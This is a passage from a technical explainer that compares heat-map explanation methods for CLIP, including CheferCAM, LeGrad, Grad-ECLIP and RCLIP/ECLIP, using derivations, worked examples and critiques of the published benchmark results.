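The code for CLIP also tends to skip most of the method by using only the last layer. Towhee's function starts at layer 11 by default, which is the last layer because numbering starts at 0. A walkthrough of the original code, *Generic Attention-model Explainability* (2022), also selects the last layer. With one layer, $R = I + \bar A$, so the image map is the class token's row of $\bar A$ and leaves out any influence a patch has through other tokens. The scale of the score then no longer matters either. However, Bousselham and colleagues describe CheferCAM as combining layers by matrix multiplication, and they attribute its low speed to this. Two maps labelled "CheferCAM" may therefore come from different calculations, as two Grad-CAM maps may.

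### Using the gradient alone

Raw attention often peaks at a few background patches. Bousselham and colleagues saw the same spots in CheferCAM maps, which is unsurprising for a method that multiplies by attention. Their own method, LeGrad, drops the attention weights and treats the gradient itself as the map. For each layer $l$ it does the following:

1. Average all of the layer's output tokens, including the class token, and take the dot product of this average with the text vector. This gives the layer a score $s^l$ of its own.
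2. Compute the gradient of $s^l$ with respect to the same layer's attention map.
3. Set negative gradients to zero and average over heads and rows, which leaves one number per column, and so per patch:

$$E^l_j = \frac{1}{H(N+1)}\sum_h\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial a^{l,(h)}_{ij}}\right)^+$$

LeGrad then drops the class token's column, averages $E^l$ over the layers and stretches the result to run from 0 to 1.

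The choice between product and gradient can change the ranking of patches. Here is part of one row of attention in one head:

| | Attention | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.015 | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| Patch 2 | 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| Patch 3 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 |

Raw attention scores patch 1 three times as high as patch 2. The gradient alone reverses that ratio, and the product of the two gives the patches equal scores. Patch 3 has the highest gradient, although the token's attention to it is close to zero.

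Bousselham and colleagues justify the gradient by applying to attention weights the same linear approximation that Simonyan and colleagues used for pixels. But this approximation can also estimate what a patch contributed. Removing a patch's attention weight $a$ changes it by $-a$, so the predicted drop in the score is the weight times the gradient, which is CheferCAM's product. The gradient alone estimates how much the score would gain from more attention to a patch. If patch 3 shows a dog but this token gives it almost no attention, LeGrad would still mark it. This may well be an advantage for finding dogs, but it is misleading as an explanation of how the model reached its score.

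Softmax also causes a problem. It makes the weights in a row sum to 1, but the gradient treats each weight as if it could change independently. Suppose we subtracted the same vector from every value vector in a head and added it back after the weighted sum. The model's output would stay the same, but every gradient in a row would shift by the same amount. With a shift of −0.4, the gradients of patches 1 and 2 would become −0.2 and 0.2, and patch 1 would drop out of that row. The map can therefore change even when the model's behavior doesn't. CheferCAM has this weakness too.

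LeGrad also explains scores that CLIP doesn't return, since at each layer it compares the text with an average over all tokens instead of with the final class token. Bousselham and colleagues defend these layer scores as "proto-decisions", arguing that the image representation forms gradually. One can test this defense by checking how well the maps predict CLIP's actual behavior, and the ablation results below give it some support.

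Both methods leave out much of the network. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learn to Rank* that attribution methods of this type may under-represent routes other than attention. CheferCAM, for instance, always gives the residual connection a weight of 1, and the feed-forward networks affect its map only through the gradients.

### SigLIP

SigLIP has an attention-pooling layer in place of a class token. Bousselham and colleagues apply this layer to the tokens of every intermediate layer, compare each pooled vector with the text, and take the gradient with respect to the pooling layer's attention weights. These weights form only one row per head, so they no longer need to average over rows. SigLIP's training applied the pooling layer only to the final layer's tokens, which makes the intermediate scores even more artificial than those for CLIP.

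On SigLIP, every method tested in the LeGrad paper, including LeGrad, highlighted the same background regions whatever the input was. To remove them, the paper computes an extra map for the empty prompt "a photo of" and sets the real map to zero wherever the extra map exceeds 0.8. It explains LeGrad's cleaner maps on CLIP by saying that background spots attract attention but have gradients close to zero. That explanation doesn't fit SigLIP well, because the spots still appear in the gradients there. If those regions do affect the score, deleting them makes the map cleaner but hides part of what the model does.

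### A large lead at a fixed threshold

Bousselham and colleagues tested localization with OpenCLIP models on ImageNet-Segmentation, as described above, and on the OpenImagesV7 validation set, which has 36,702 images and 5,827 labels. In OpenImagesV7, annotators marked individual points as on or off an object. Each method makes one map for every class present in an image, and the researchers compute IoU over the marked points instead of all pixels. Both tests use the fixed threshold of 0.5 on the stretched map.

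Their comparison includes TextSpan, a gradient-free method from *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. TextSpan splits CLIP's image vector into contributions from individual heads and image locations, so each location's contribution can be compared with the text. All results are in percent, and the ImageNet columns are for ViT-B/16.

| Method | ImageNet mIoU | ImageNet mAP | OpenImages mIoU, ViT-B/16 | OpenImages mIoU, ViT-H/14 |
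|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 40.64 | 74.47 | 8.75 | 5.82 |
| Raw attention | 43.83 | 76.05 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.50 | 70.30 | 8.72 | 2.46 |
| AttentionCAM | – | – | 5.87 | 1.20 |
| CheferCAM | 47.47 | 78.29 | 5.87 | 9.49 |
| TextSpan | 40.26 | 81.40 | 9.44 | 23.74 |
| LeGrad | 58.66 | 82.49 | 48.38 | 46.51 |

On OpenImagesV7, LeGrad scores about five times as high as the next best method with ViT-B/16 and twice as high with the larger ViT-H/14. Averaging over layers doesn't explain this lead, because it only raised Grad-CAM's result from 8.72 to 9.51. Much of the lead may come from the threshold.

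Suppose that in an image of ten patches, the three on the object have a value of 0.04, one isolated background patch has 0.10, and the other six have 0.01. Stretching the values to the range 0 to 1 gives the isolated patch 1, the object patches 0.33 and the rest 0. At a threshold of 0.5, only the isolated patch counts as object, so the IoU is 0. Taking the square root of every stretched value raises the object patches to 0.58. The predicted region then includes all three object patches and the isolated patch, and the IoU rises to 0.75. The square root doesn't change the order of the patches, so it wouldn't change a deletion or insertion curve.

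LeGrad averages over heads, rows and layers, which probably makes its heatmap more even and lifts more of the object above half the maximum. The mAP scores also suggest this. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a map ranks object pixels above the rest, without using a single threshold. On the same ImageNet photographs, LeGrad leads TextSpan by 18.4 points in mIoU but only 1.1 in mAP, and it leads CheferCAM by 11.2 points in mIoU but only 4.2 in mAP.

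The OpenImagesV7 results for ViT-B/16 also give reason for caution, because Rollout scores higher than CheferCAM even though it draws the same map for every label in an image, while CheferCAM's maps depend on the text. A test of whether maps find the named object shouldn't normally produce this result. LeGrad's maps are clearly better suited to a threshold of 0.5 and rank pixels somewhat better, but the fivefold lead is weak evidence of how much better they explain CLIP.

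### Erasing pixels

The perturbation tests depend only on the ranking, so the threshold plays no part in them. Bousselham and colleagues ran these erasing tests on 50,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the model's average accuracy with maps of the correct class:

| Method | ViT-B/16, coldest first (higher is better) | ViT-B/16, hottest first (lower is better) | ViT-H/14, coldest first | ViT-H/14, hottest first |
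|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 44.36 | 23.03 | 49.37 | 32.91 |
| Raw attention | 46.97 | 20.23 | 54.42 | 29.25 |
| AttentionCAM | 39.68 | 34.12 | 51.65 | 36.56 |
| CheferCAM | 49.28 | 17.70 | 56.56 | 26.16 |
| TextSpan | 52.81 | 14.26 | 61.91 | 19.14 |
| LeGrad | 52.27 | 13.97 | 61.72 | 18.26 |

LeGrad's lead over TextSpan nearly disappears here. LeGrad does slightly better when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first, but slightly worse when the lowest-scoring ones are. (The paper's discussion wrongly describes LeGrad as slightly superior in the second case.) Both clearly outperform CheferCAM, which outperforms raw attention, so multiplying by the gradient does help. AttentionCAM does worse than raw attention on both models, which suggests that a single gradient weight per head is worse than a plain average.

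CheferCAM seems to trail LeGrad by somewhat more on CLIP than on a classifier. On a ViT-B/16 classifier trained on ImageNet, LeGrad led by 0.7 points (56.43 to 55.70) when the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first. On the OpenCLIP model of the same size, the gap was 3.0 points.

The researchers also repeated the tests with maps for the class the model predicted, whether or not it was correct. Rollout and raw attention got identical results because their maps don't depend on the class. On ViT-H/14, when the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first, CheferCAM scored 56.55 with maps for the predicted class and 56.56 with maps for the correct one, while LeGrad scored 60.02 and 61.72. The two classes are the same whenever the model is right, so the difference can't be large for any method. But CheferCAM's maps on this model still seem to depend much more on the attention weights than on the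 text.

### How many layers to include

An ablation on ViT-L/14 tests LeGrad's two main design choices, the ReLU and the layer scores, again erasing the pixels scored lowest first. With neither, average accuracy was 47.81 percent. The ReLU alone raised it to 49.32, the layer scores alone to 52.01, and both together to 54.48. Gradually letting negative gradients back in made the result steadily worse. So the layer scores, which CLIP never returns, help predict which pixels its accuracy depends on.

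LeGrad is also fast for a method that uses every layer. It produced an average of 96 maps per second over 1,000 images on ViT-B/16, compared with 108 for Grad-CAM, 21 for CheferCAM and 3.8 for TextSpan. TextSpan is about as faithful, so LeGrad's most obvious practical advantage over it is speed.

The best number of layers to include depends on the model and the test. In the erasing test, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 improved as Bousselham and colleagues included more layers, but ViT-B/16 did best with few. They infer that larger models build up the class token's information over more layers. Models of the same size also differ. On PASCAL VOC images, the gradients inside the object's outline were strongest in the last layer of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and in the second-to-last layer of MetaCLIP, which has the same architecture but different training data.

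On OpenImagesV7, however, adding layers improved the results for all three models, including ViT-B/16, until the gains levelled off. For ViT-B/16, the extra layers made the maps match the objects better but made them a less accurate guide to which pixels the model depends on.

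## How does Grad-ECLIP use value vectors to explain the score?

CheferCAM and LeGrad start from attention maps and measure how the score changes when a token attends more to a patch. Grad-ECLIP (gradient-based visual explanation for CLIP) starts from the value vectors, which hold the information that attention passes to the class token. Zhao and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024) as an alternative to methods built on attention maps, which they describe as extremely sparse in CLIP. The two approaches are still closely related, and much of the difference between them comes from two changes Grad-ECLIP makes to CLIP's attention.

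### Splitting the score by layer

Because of the residual connections, the class token's final vector is a running total. Let $z^l$ be its vector after layer $l$, and $o^l$ what attention adds to it in that layer. Zhao and colleagues write $P$ for the step from the final vector to the image vector $u$, and split $u$ into one part per layer:

$$u = P(z^{12}) = P(z^{11} + o^{12}) \approx P(z^{11}) + P(o^{12}) \approx \dots \approx P(z^0) + \sum_{l=1}^{12} P(o^l)$$

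The approximation is to treat $P$ as linear, so that applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. However, CLIP's final normalization isn't linear. The equation also has no separate term for the feed-forward networks, which add their output to the class token in every layer.

Zhao and colleagues then assume that $u$ and the text vector $t$ both have length 1, so that the cosine becomes a dot product and splits in the same way:

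$$s = t \cdot u \approx t \cdot P(z^0) + \sum_{l=1}^{12} t \cdot P(o^l)$$

For the image encoder they keep only the last layer's term. From here on, $o$ means $o^{12}$.

### One gradient for all patches

The next step approximates the last layer's term by a weighted sum of the channels of $o$, written $w \cdot o$. Zhao and colleagues choose the weights so that this sum has the same gradient as the score, which gives

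$$w = \frac{\partial s}{\partial o}$$

In practice, backpropagation computes $w$ through the network's actual final layers, including the feed-forward network and the normalization. The derivation leaves out their curvature, but $w$ still reflects how they respond to small changes.

The expression $w \cdot o$ matches the score's gradient but not its value, because it leaves out the constant that a tangent line needs. For a cosine, the dot product of a vector with the score's gradient at that vector is always zero, because lengthening a vector doesn't change its angle to another. The earlier vector $u = (3, 4)$ had a score of 0.6 and a gradient of (0.128, −0.096), but $3 \times 0.128 - 4 \times 0.096 = 0$. So if the layers' parts added up to $u$, their gradient-weighted contributions would add up to zero instead of to the score. The heat values are therefore only useful for comparing patches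 with each other, and a heat of 0.2 on a dog patch doesn't mean that the dog supplied 0.2 of the similarity.

The last step brings in the patches. The attention output is a weighted sum of value vectors, $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and substituting this gives

$$w \cdot o = \sum_i a_i\,(w \cdot v_i), \qquad H_i = \text{ReLU}\big(a_i\,(w \cdot v_i)\big)$$

This split needs no further approximation, but the map leaves out the class token's own value, and the ReLU discards patches that lower the score.

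In Grad-CAM, each channel has a separate gradient at every position, and averaging them can cancel a channel that matters at one position. In Grad-ECLIP, the score depends on the last layer's values only through the single vector $o$, so each channel has one gradient and no averaging is needed. The same $w$ applies to all 196 patches. Backpropagation can also stop at the last layer, which keeps the method fast (about 0.017 seconds per image in Zhao and colleagues' test).

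### The loosened weight

Zhao and colleagues don't use the attention weight $a_i$ in their final method. They found that the softmax output was so sparse that the maps looked like raw attention, and they argue that it can miss important information spread over several places. They replace it with a "loosened" weight, which rescales the query-key products so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

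$$\lambda_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i - \min_j q \cdot k_j}{\max_j q \cdot k_j - \min_j q \cdot k_j}, \qquad H_i = \text{ReLU}\big(\lambda_i\,(w \cdot v_i)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the class token's query. Suppose there are three patches and two channels, with $w = (1, -0.5)$ and values $v_A = (1, 0.4)$, $v_B = (0.1, 0.4)$ and $v_C = (0.5, 0.5)$. The query-key products, divided by the square root of the key dimension, are 7, 3 and 9.

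| | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w \cdot v_i$ | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.25 |
| Query-key product | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Softmax weight | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.879 |
| Heat with softmax weight | 0.095 | 0 | 0.220 |
| Loosened weight | 0.667 | 0 | 1 |
| Heat with loosened weight | 0.533 | 0 | 0.25 |

With softmax weights, C is more than twice as hot as A, but loosening the weights reverses this and makes A more than twice as hot as C. The model's attention to C is 7.4 times its attention to A, whereas the loosened weights differ only by a factor of 1.5, so the values now determine which is hotter.

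The parts also no longer sum to $w \cdot o$. Before the ReLU, the softmax version sums to 0.315, which is exactly $w \cdot o$, but the loosened version sums to 0.783, which doesn't correspond to any quantity in the model. The replacement is a different weighting, although Zhao and colleagues write it as an approximation. The derivation gives no reason to prefer it, so the case for it has to come from experiments.

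The loosened weight $\lambda_i$ also gives the patch with the lowest product a heat of zero, however strongly its value matches the text. Like raw attention, $\lambda_i$ is the same for every text, so the map depends on the text only through $w$.

According to Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, the algorithm first scales the query and every key to length 1, a step the formula above doesn't show, so the products become cosines. A longer key pointing in the same direction gets more weight in attention, but its length doesn't affect the loosened weight. In their example, $q = (1, 0)$, $k_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $k_2 = (1.414, 1.414)$. The ordinary products are 0.8 and 1.414, so attention favors the second patch. The cosines are 0.8 and 0.707, so the loosened weight is 1 for the first patch and 0 for the second. (They print the first weight as 8.60, which is impossible on a scale from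 0 to 1.) The loosened weight can therefore change the order of the patches as well as flatten the differences between them.

### How this relates to attention gradients

If the class token takes slightly more from patch $i$, so that $a_i$ rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its attention output moves by $\varepsilon v_i$ and the score changes by about $\varepsilon\,(w \cdot v_i)$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_i} = w \cdot v_i$$

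The quantity Grad-ECLIP computes from value vectors equals the gradient of the attention weight, which is the starting point of CheferCAM and LeGrad. Cui and Fan prove this for single-head attention. They also built Attention-ECLIP, which takes the attention gradient directly and keeps the loosened weight. On 1,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 COCO samples, its results matched Grad-ECLIP's except for small differences, which they attribute to rounding, randomness and implementation details.

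The same reasoning works with several heads. Each head $h$ produces its own slice $o^{(h)}$ of the attention output, so $w$ and the values can be cut into matching slices:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a^{(h)}_i} = w^{(h)} \cdot v^{(h)}_i$$

In the last layer's class-token row, and before any negative values are set to zero, the choice of spatial weight then determines which method one gets:

- With softmax weights, each head contributes $a^{(h)}_i\,(w^{(h)} \cdot v^{(h)}_i)$, which is attention times its gradient, as in CheferCAM.
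- With $\lambda_i = 1$, each head contributes $w^{(h)} \cdot v^{(h)}_i$, which is the attention gradient alone, as in LeGrad.

Grad-CAM also fits this scheme when applied to the value vectors of a single-head layer. The gradient of the score with respect to $v_i$ is $a_i w$. Multiplying this by $v_i$ at each position, as HiResCAM does, gives the softmax version. Averaging the gradient over the patches first, as Grad-CAM does, leaves $w$ times a constant, which removes each patch's attention weight and gives the $\lambda_i = 1$ version. Averaging does less damage here than in a ResNet because the gradients at different patches all point in the same direction and can't cancel.

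The complete methods still differ in several ways. CheferCAM sets negative products to zero in each head before averaging, whereas Grad-ECLIP adds up all channels first. Suppose one patch has products of 0.3 and −0.2 in two heads, and another has 0.1 in both. CheferCAM gives them 0.15 and 0.10, but adding first gives 0.1 and 0.2, which reverses their order. The full CheferCAM also carries relevance through all the layers with its rule for $R$. LeGrad sets negative gradients to zero in each head and averages over the rows of all tokens. It can use those rows because it replaces CLIP's score with layer scores based on the average token. The gradient of CLIP's own score in the last layer is zero for every row except the class token's.

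Grad-ECLIP also has the weakness of attention gradients noted earlier. Shifting all the value vectors by the same amount can change the map without changing CLIP's output. In the example above, a shift of −0.4 would turn 0.8, −0.1 and 0.25 into 0.4, −0.5 and −0.15, and patch C would disappear from the map.

Cui and Fan conclude that methods based on intermediate features are just a variant of those based on attention, and their algebra is right. Grad-ECLIP and CheferCAM can still produce different maps, because the loosened weight and the point at which negative values drop out can both change the ranking of patches.

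### How much each part contributes

Zhao and colleagues tested the method without the loosened weight by setting $\lambda_i = 1$. For ImageNet, they used the classification test described earlier. For COCO, they used retrieval, where CLIP finds the right image for a caption or the right caption for an image. They changed the images step by step and recorded how often the correct match still came first. They tested localization on ImageNet photographs with object outlines.

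| Test | With loosened weight | With $\lambda_i = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| IMD, ImageNet top-1 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
| IMD, COCO image retrieval | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| IMD, COCO text retrieval | 0.051 | −0.009 |
| Pointing game | 89.0% | 83.6% |
| Heat inside the object | 60.0% | 44.1% |
| IoU with the object's outline | 28.7% | 33.1% |

On ImageNet, $w \cdot v_i$ accounts for most of the advantage, and the loosened weight adds a little. On COCO, nearly all of the advantage disappears without the loosened weight. COCO scenes contain more objects, so suppressing heat on the background may matter more there. The weight lowers the IoU because it also reduces the heat on parts of the object, which then fall below the threshold. The share of heat inside the object still rises because the weight removes even more heat from the surroundings.

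These tests support using the loosened weight instead of no weight, but they don't compare it with the softmax weights that the derivation leads to. Zhao and colleagues reject the softmax version because its maps look sparse, but a sparse map can still be faithful. If CLIP's class token takes most of its information from a few patches, an accurate map of the last layer should be sparse.

They also varied how many layers the map includes, counting back from the last. The table shows IMD for image retrieval on COCO. They removed and restored pixels for the image encoder and words for the text encoder.

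| Layers included | Image encoder | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | −0.006 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| 4 | −0.044 | 0.025 |
| 8 | −0.183 | 0.030 |
| 10 | −0.141 | 0.028 |
| 12 | −0.147 | 0.013 |

For images, using one layer works best, and using eight does much worse than raw attention, which scored −0.046 on the same test. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the lower layers, which they say hold less semantic information and add noise. This is plausible, and LeGrad's maps for ViT-B/16 also did best with few layers in the erasing test. But it fits poorly with the derivation, which began by approximating the score as a sum over all the layers. If that approximation were good and each layer's map were accurate, adding layers should have made the ranking more faithful.

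This may be partly because a patch token in an early layer can affect the score by many routes. Its information can pass to other patch tokens and reach the class token in a later layer. Grad-ECLIP's map for an early layer includes only the information that passes directly from patch tokens to the class token in that layer. In the last layer, this is the only route left, so the map doesn't miss any routes. But it still shows only which patch tokens the information came from, and by then each one contains information from other parts of the image.

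### Running CLIP with one head

Zhao and colleagues use single-head attention both in the derivation and when they run the model. To make a map with ViT-B/16, they merge the twelve heads of the layer being explained, so that one softmax over all 768 channels replaces twelve separate ones. This produces a different model with the same parameters.

The merged query-key product is a scaled sum of those from the separate heads:

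$$\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{768}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{12}} \sum_{h=1}^{12} \frac{q^{(h)} \cdot k^{(h)}_i}{\sqrt{64}}$$

Merging the heads gives even more weight to patches with high products across heads, while differences between heads tend to cancel. For example, suppose one head has scaled products of 4 for a dog patch and 0 for a grass patch, and another has 0 and 4. Separately, each head puts 98 percent of its weight on the patch with the higher product. After merging, both patches have a product of $4/\sqrt{2} = 2.83$, so every channel takes half from the dog and half from the grass. This changes the information in the class token, and the gradient $w$ also comes from the altered model.

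Zhao and colleagues chose single-head attention because of how the maps look. With multi-head attention, the maps for "dog" and "car" also highlighted some of the surroundings, and separate maps for each head highlighted different regions, some outside the object. They infer that multiple heads help CLIP encode context, while a single softmax picks out the most important information. But if CLIP uses that context to compute its score, an explanation of the score should show it. A map that leaves it out may be cleaner because it describes a model that relies less on context.

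Cui and Fan measured how far the altered model departs from CLIP on two images, each with its own text and with the other's:

| Pair | Original CLIP | Single head in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1, own text | 29.10 | 17.55 |
| Image 2, own text | 35.06 | 17.50 |
| Image 1, other text | 14.11 | 15.71 |
| Image 2, other text | 16.26 | 22.53 |

The scores for the correct pairs drop sharply, and the altered model matches image 2 with the wrong text. Two images can't show how often this happens, but they do show that merging the heads can change the model's results for the worse. Cui and Fan argue that an explanation should be faithful to the original model. They accept surrogate models (simpler stand-ins for the model being explained) only if someone has checked that they behave like the original. Grad-ECLIP reuses CLIP's parameters in a different structure without retraining, so nothing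 guarantees that the altered model behaves like CLIP.

They also object that the altered model gives weak scores while its heat maps look excellent, and propose as a second principle that explanations should align with a model's performance. This objection is less convincing. A map compares regions, so a low score can still come mostly from the right region. If the dog patches raise a low score more than any other patches, a faithful map will highlight the dog.

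Cui and Fan's explanation for why the maps look good is more useful. They made the last layer's attention map the only adjustable part of the altered model and updated it step by step to raise the score. As the score improved, the map of attention times gradient changed. The loosened weight stayed the same because it comes from the queries and keys, which the updates didn't touch. They take this to mean that the gradient shows where the model should attend, while the attention map shows where it does attend. By flattening the attention, Grad-ECLIP puts more emphasis on the gradient. The example with three patches showed the same effect: patch A received only 12 percent of the attention but became the hottest, because more attention to it would have raised the score.

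Grad-ECLIP's maps may still be a good guide to CLIP. Zhao and colleagues report that Grad-ECLIP had the highest IMD of the eight methods compared on ImageNet, so its ranking of pixels does predict how CLIP's accuracy responds to changes in those pixels. But the derivation alone can't justify relying on the maps, because it describes neither the weight nor the attention heads that CLIP actually uses.

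### The text encoder and other models

To explain the words, Grad-ECLIP swaps the roles of the two encoders. It holds the image vector fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the attention output at the end-of-text marker, and combines it with the words' value vectors. Each word then gets a heat value, just as a patch does. Zhao and colleagues add up the maps of the last eight layers because the text encoder's IMD peaked at that number. They chose it using the same COCO validation images on which they report the text results, so those results are slightly optimistic, although six layers do almost as well (0.028 against 0.030). The loosened weight matters here too, since IMD for image retrieval falls to 0.001 without it.

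Using eight layers also means merging the heads in all eight, as Cui and Fan describe. If the image ablation did the same, part of the drop with more layers may come from the larger change to the model rather than from noise in the lower layers.

For CLIP's ResNet models, Grad-ECLIP uses the final attention-pooling layer, with grid positions in place of patch tokens. The derivation fits these models better than a Transformer because no feed-forward network or layer normalization follows the pooling. The path from the attention output to the image vector is therefore linear, apart from the cosine's division by length. Merging the attention heads still changes the model. Zhao and colleagues show example maps from ResNet-50 with less background noise than Grad-CAM's.

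The method also works on other Transformers in which the score depends on one token's attention output. For an ordinary image classifier, the class score replaces the cosine, and the resulting maps contained some background noise. Zhao and colleagues also tried BLIP, a model trained to match images with text and to generate captions. For a photograph of a tench, BLIP's map highlighted the fins, while CLIP's highlighted the body. For "a dog is playing with a frisbee", BLIP's map put more heat on the dog, and CLIP's put more on the frisbee. These differences could reflect what the models rely on, but two examples can't rule out that the method's approximations fail differently on each model.

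ALBEF, another image-text model, is harder to explain with Grad-ECLIP because extra attention layers after its encoders mix image and text. Grad-ECLIP assumes a roughly linear path from the last attention output to the final image vector, which the extra layers break. Zhao and colleagues leave extending the method to ALBEF for future work.

Kamal and Oates (2025), in *MedGrad E-CLIP*, adapted the method to photographs of skin lesions. They replaced the loosened weight with the local entropy of the pixels, which measures how varied the brightness is around each point. They judged the maps by eye and left insertion and deletion tests to future work. Because the entropy comes from the photograph and not from CLIP, it can make a detailed region stand out even if the model hardly used that region.

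## Why do CLIP's maps highlight the background and isolated spots?

CLIP's heat maps have two common faults. Some are opposite maps, which are hotter on the background than on the object named in the text. Maps can also have noisy activations, which are high values at places unrelated to the text, often single patches in an empty part of the picture. One map can have both faults, but each is clearest in a different kind of map, and they probably have different causes.

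Opposite maps have a negative mean score contrast (mSC). In 2023, Li and colleagues measured it for the patch-text similarity maps of five CLIP models, with these results in percent:

| Model | ImageNet-S50 | VOC 2012 | PASCAL Context | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.50 | −27.88 | −14.02 | −19.17 |
| ResNet-101 | −23.30 | −23.48 | −9.90 | −17.31 |
| ViT-B/32 | −21.86 | −24.06 | −17.68 | −21.02 |
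| ViT-B/16 | −18.84 | −19.86 | −16.73 | −23.37 |
| ViT-L/14 | −18.34 | −24.42 | −20.26 | −27.51 |

All twenty values are negative. A map of random values would score about zero, so something systematic shifts heat away from the object. Position could be part of the cause, since photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and a map that was always hotter near the edges would score below zero.

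Grad-CAM also highlights the background on PASCAL Context, as it did on ImageNet-S50. With ViT-B/16, its mSC is −14.68, almost as low as the similarity map's −16.73. CheferCAM, which starts from attention weights instead of features at the patch positions, has an mSC of 3.95. Its maps highlight the foreground more than the background on average, but they often have isolated spots.

### Blaming the pooling

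The simplest repair is to turn the map upside down. In 2022, Li and colleagues called this RCLIP (Reversed CLIP). If $M$ is the stretched similarity map, the new map is $1 - M$, which reverses the sign of the contrast and keeps its size. (In the 2023 paper, RCLIP scores 16.14 on ImageNet-S50 with ViT-B/16, where the original map scores −18.84. The formula doesn't allow such a difference, so the two numbers probably come from different runs.)

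RCLIP localizes objects surprisingly well. Averaged over three datasets with ViT-B/16, its mIoU was 36.13 percent, compared with 29.53 for CheferCAM and 19.09 for Grad-CAM. But its formula doesn't explain why patches that match the text less should matter more to the score. A map can therefore localize objects well without explaining how CLIP scored them.

To find the cause, the researchers first replaced CLIP's image encoder with one that started from the weights of DINO, a model trained on images alone. DINO's attention maps outline objects much better than CLIP's, and so did the new encoder's. But its similarity map still highlighted the background instead of the object, so they ruled out poor image features.

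They then froze CLIP's ViT-B/16 and trained a new pair of projections, one for the image and one for the text, on three million captioned images. The only thing they varied was the pooling, the step that turns many patch tokens into one image vector:

| Pooling | mIoU | mSC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17.90 | −13.86 |
| Average | 19.14 | −4.11 |
| Maximum of each channel | 35.45 | 16.67 |

Only max pooling gave a map that highlighted the object rather than the background. Li and colleagues attribute the inverted maps to "average-like" pooling, which they think shifts features between the object and the background. A simpler reason may be that the average of the patches can match a text even if the object's patch doesn't. Suppose a dog patch has a dot product of −1 with the text vector for "dog", and three grass patches have 1 each. The average is 0.5, so a training loss that depends only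 on the average won't correct the dog patch.

The experiment shows that the frozen patch tokens already distinguish objects from backgrounds, and that a different projection can make the map highlight the objects instead of the background. It doesn't show that pooling caused the reversal when OpenAI trained CLIP. Testing that would require retraining the whole model with another kind of pooling. Average pooling came much closer to zero than attention pooling, although Li and colleagues treat the two as alike.

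Their evidence for the shift itself is weak. For each of CLIP's 512 output channels, they marked the patch with the value closest to the pooled value, once under max pooling and once under attention pooling. When the object filled between a quarter and three quarters of the image, one mark fell on the object and the other on the background in 248 channels on average. Chance would produce about the same count. If an object fills half the image and the second mark lands on a random patch, the two marks will be split this way about half the time, or in 256 channels.

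ECLIP (Explainable CLIP), the trained fix from the same paper, adds a mask to the max pooling. During training, it multiplies the patch tokens by a DINO attention map so that patches on prominent objects are more likely to supply the maximum. The mask raised mSC from 16.67 to 26.16 in the ablation. ECLIP with ViT-B/16 averaged an mSC of 22.56 over the three datasets, compared with −19.13 for the original similarity map.

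The original projections still compute CLIP's score, so its classification results stay the same, but ECLIP's map shows a similarity that CLIP never uses. ECLIP's improvement over plain max pooling also adds little evidence that pooling causes CLIP's maps to highlight the background, since the DINO mask directly trains the new projections to favor prominent objects.

### Blaming attention and the feed-forward networks

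In the 2023 paper, which has the same first author, Li and colleagues instead argue that CLIP's attention links patches that show different things. Queries and keys come from different projections, and CLIP's training has no labels that would teach the model to make dog patches attend to other dog patches.

They measured this with the foreground share of attention. They took the patch with the highest value on the similarity map and averaged its last-layer attention over heads. With $A_i$ for the attention to patch $i$ and $G_i$ equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the share is

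$$\text{FSR} = \frac{\sum_i A_i\,G_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Only a few examples had a high share with CLIP's own attention, but most did with value-value attention, which computes its weights by comparing value vectors with each other.

If Li and colleagues picked each method's hottest patch from that method's own map, the low shares may only reflect that CLIP's maps highlight the background instead of the object. In these opposite maps, the hottest patch is usually on the background. If that patch gives 80 percent of its attention to other background patches, its foreground share is only 0.2, even though it attends mostly to patches of its own kind.

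Better evidence comes from replacing CLIP's attention with value-value attention in the last layer alone. Without any training, this changed the mSC on PASCAL Context from −16.73 to 29.13, so the last layer's query-key attention is part of the cause. But links between unlike regions may not be the reason, because the replacement also changes other things. For example, it tends to give each patch a large weight on itself, which preserves more of that patch's own information.

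Li and colleagues also suspect that the feed-forward networks contribute to the problem. For each attention block and feed-forward network in ViT-B/16, they projected what it adds to the class token into the space shared with text, then computed the cosine between the result and texts naming the objects in the image. The feed-forward outputs were less similar to these texts than the attention outputs were. The last feed-forward output had a cosine of only 0.1231, lower than CLIP's average cosine for texts naming absent objects. Li and colleagues conclude that feed-forward networks push the features toward wrong labels.

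This conclusion doesn't follow from the measurement. The choice of label depends on the difference between an output's similarity to the right text and its similarity to the wrong one. An output with a cosine of 0.12 with "dog" and 0.05 with "cat" still favors "dog". The measurement also used the class token, whereas the opposite map comes from the patch tokens. In the repaired model, leaving out the feed-forward networks only raised mSC from 32.30 to 34.32, so they seem to matter much less than attention.

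The pooling and attention diagnoses overlap in a Transformer-based CLIP, because the last attention layer does the pooling. Only the class token's query in that layer affects the score, so training did not optimize the layer's query projection for patch tokens. The similarity map nevertheless depends on the attention that the patch queries produce. The patches' values did affect the score, which may be why comparing values works better.

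Untrained patch outputs would explain why both new projections and new attention weights can repair the map. But they don't explain why the original maps so consistently score the background above the object. If the patch outputs were merely untrained, we would expect the contrast between object and background to be scattered around zero.

### Spots that remain when the text is empty

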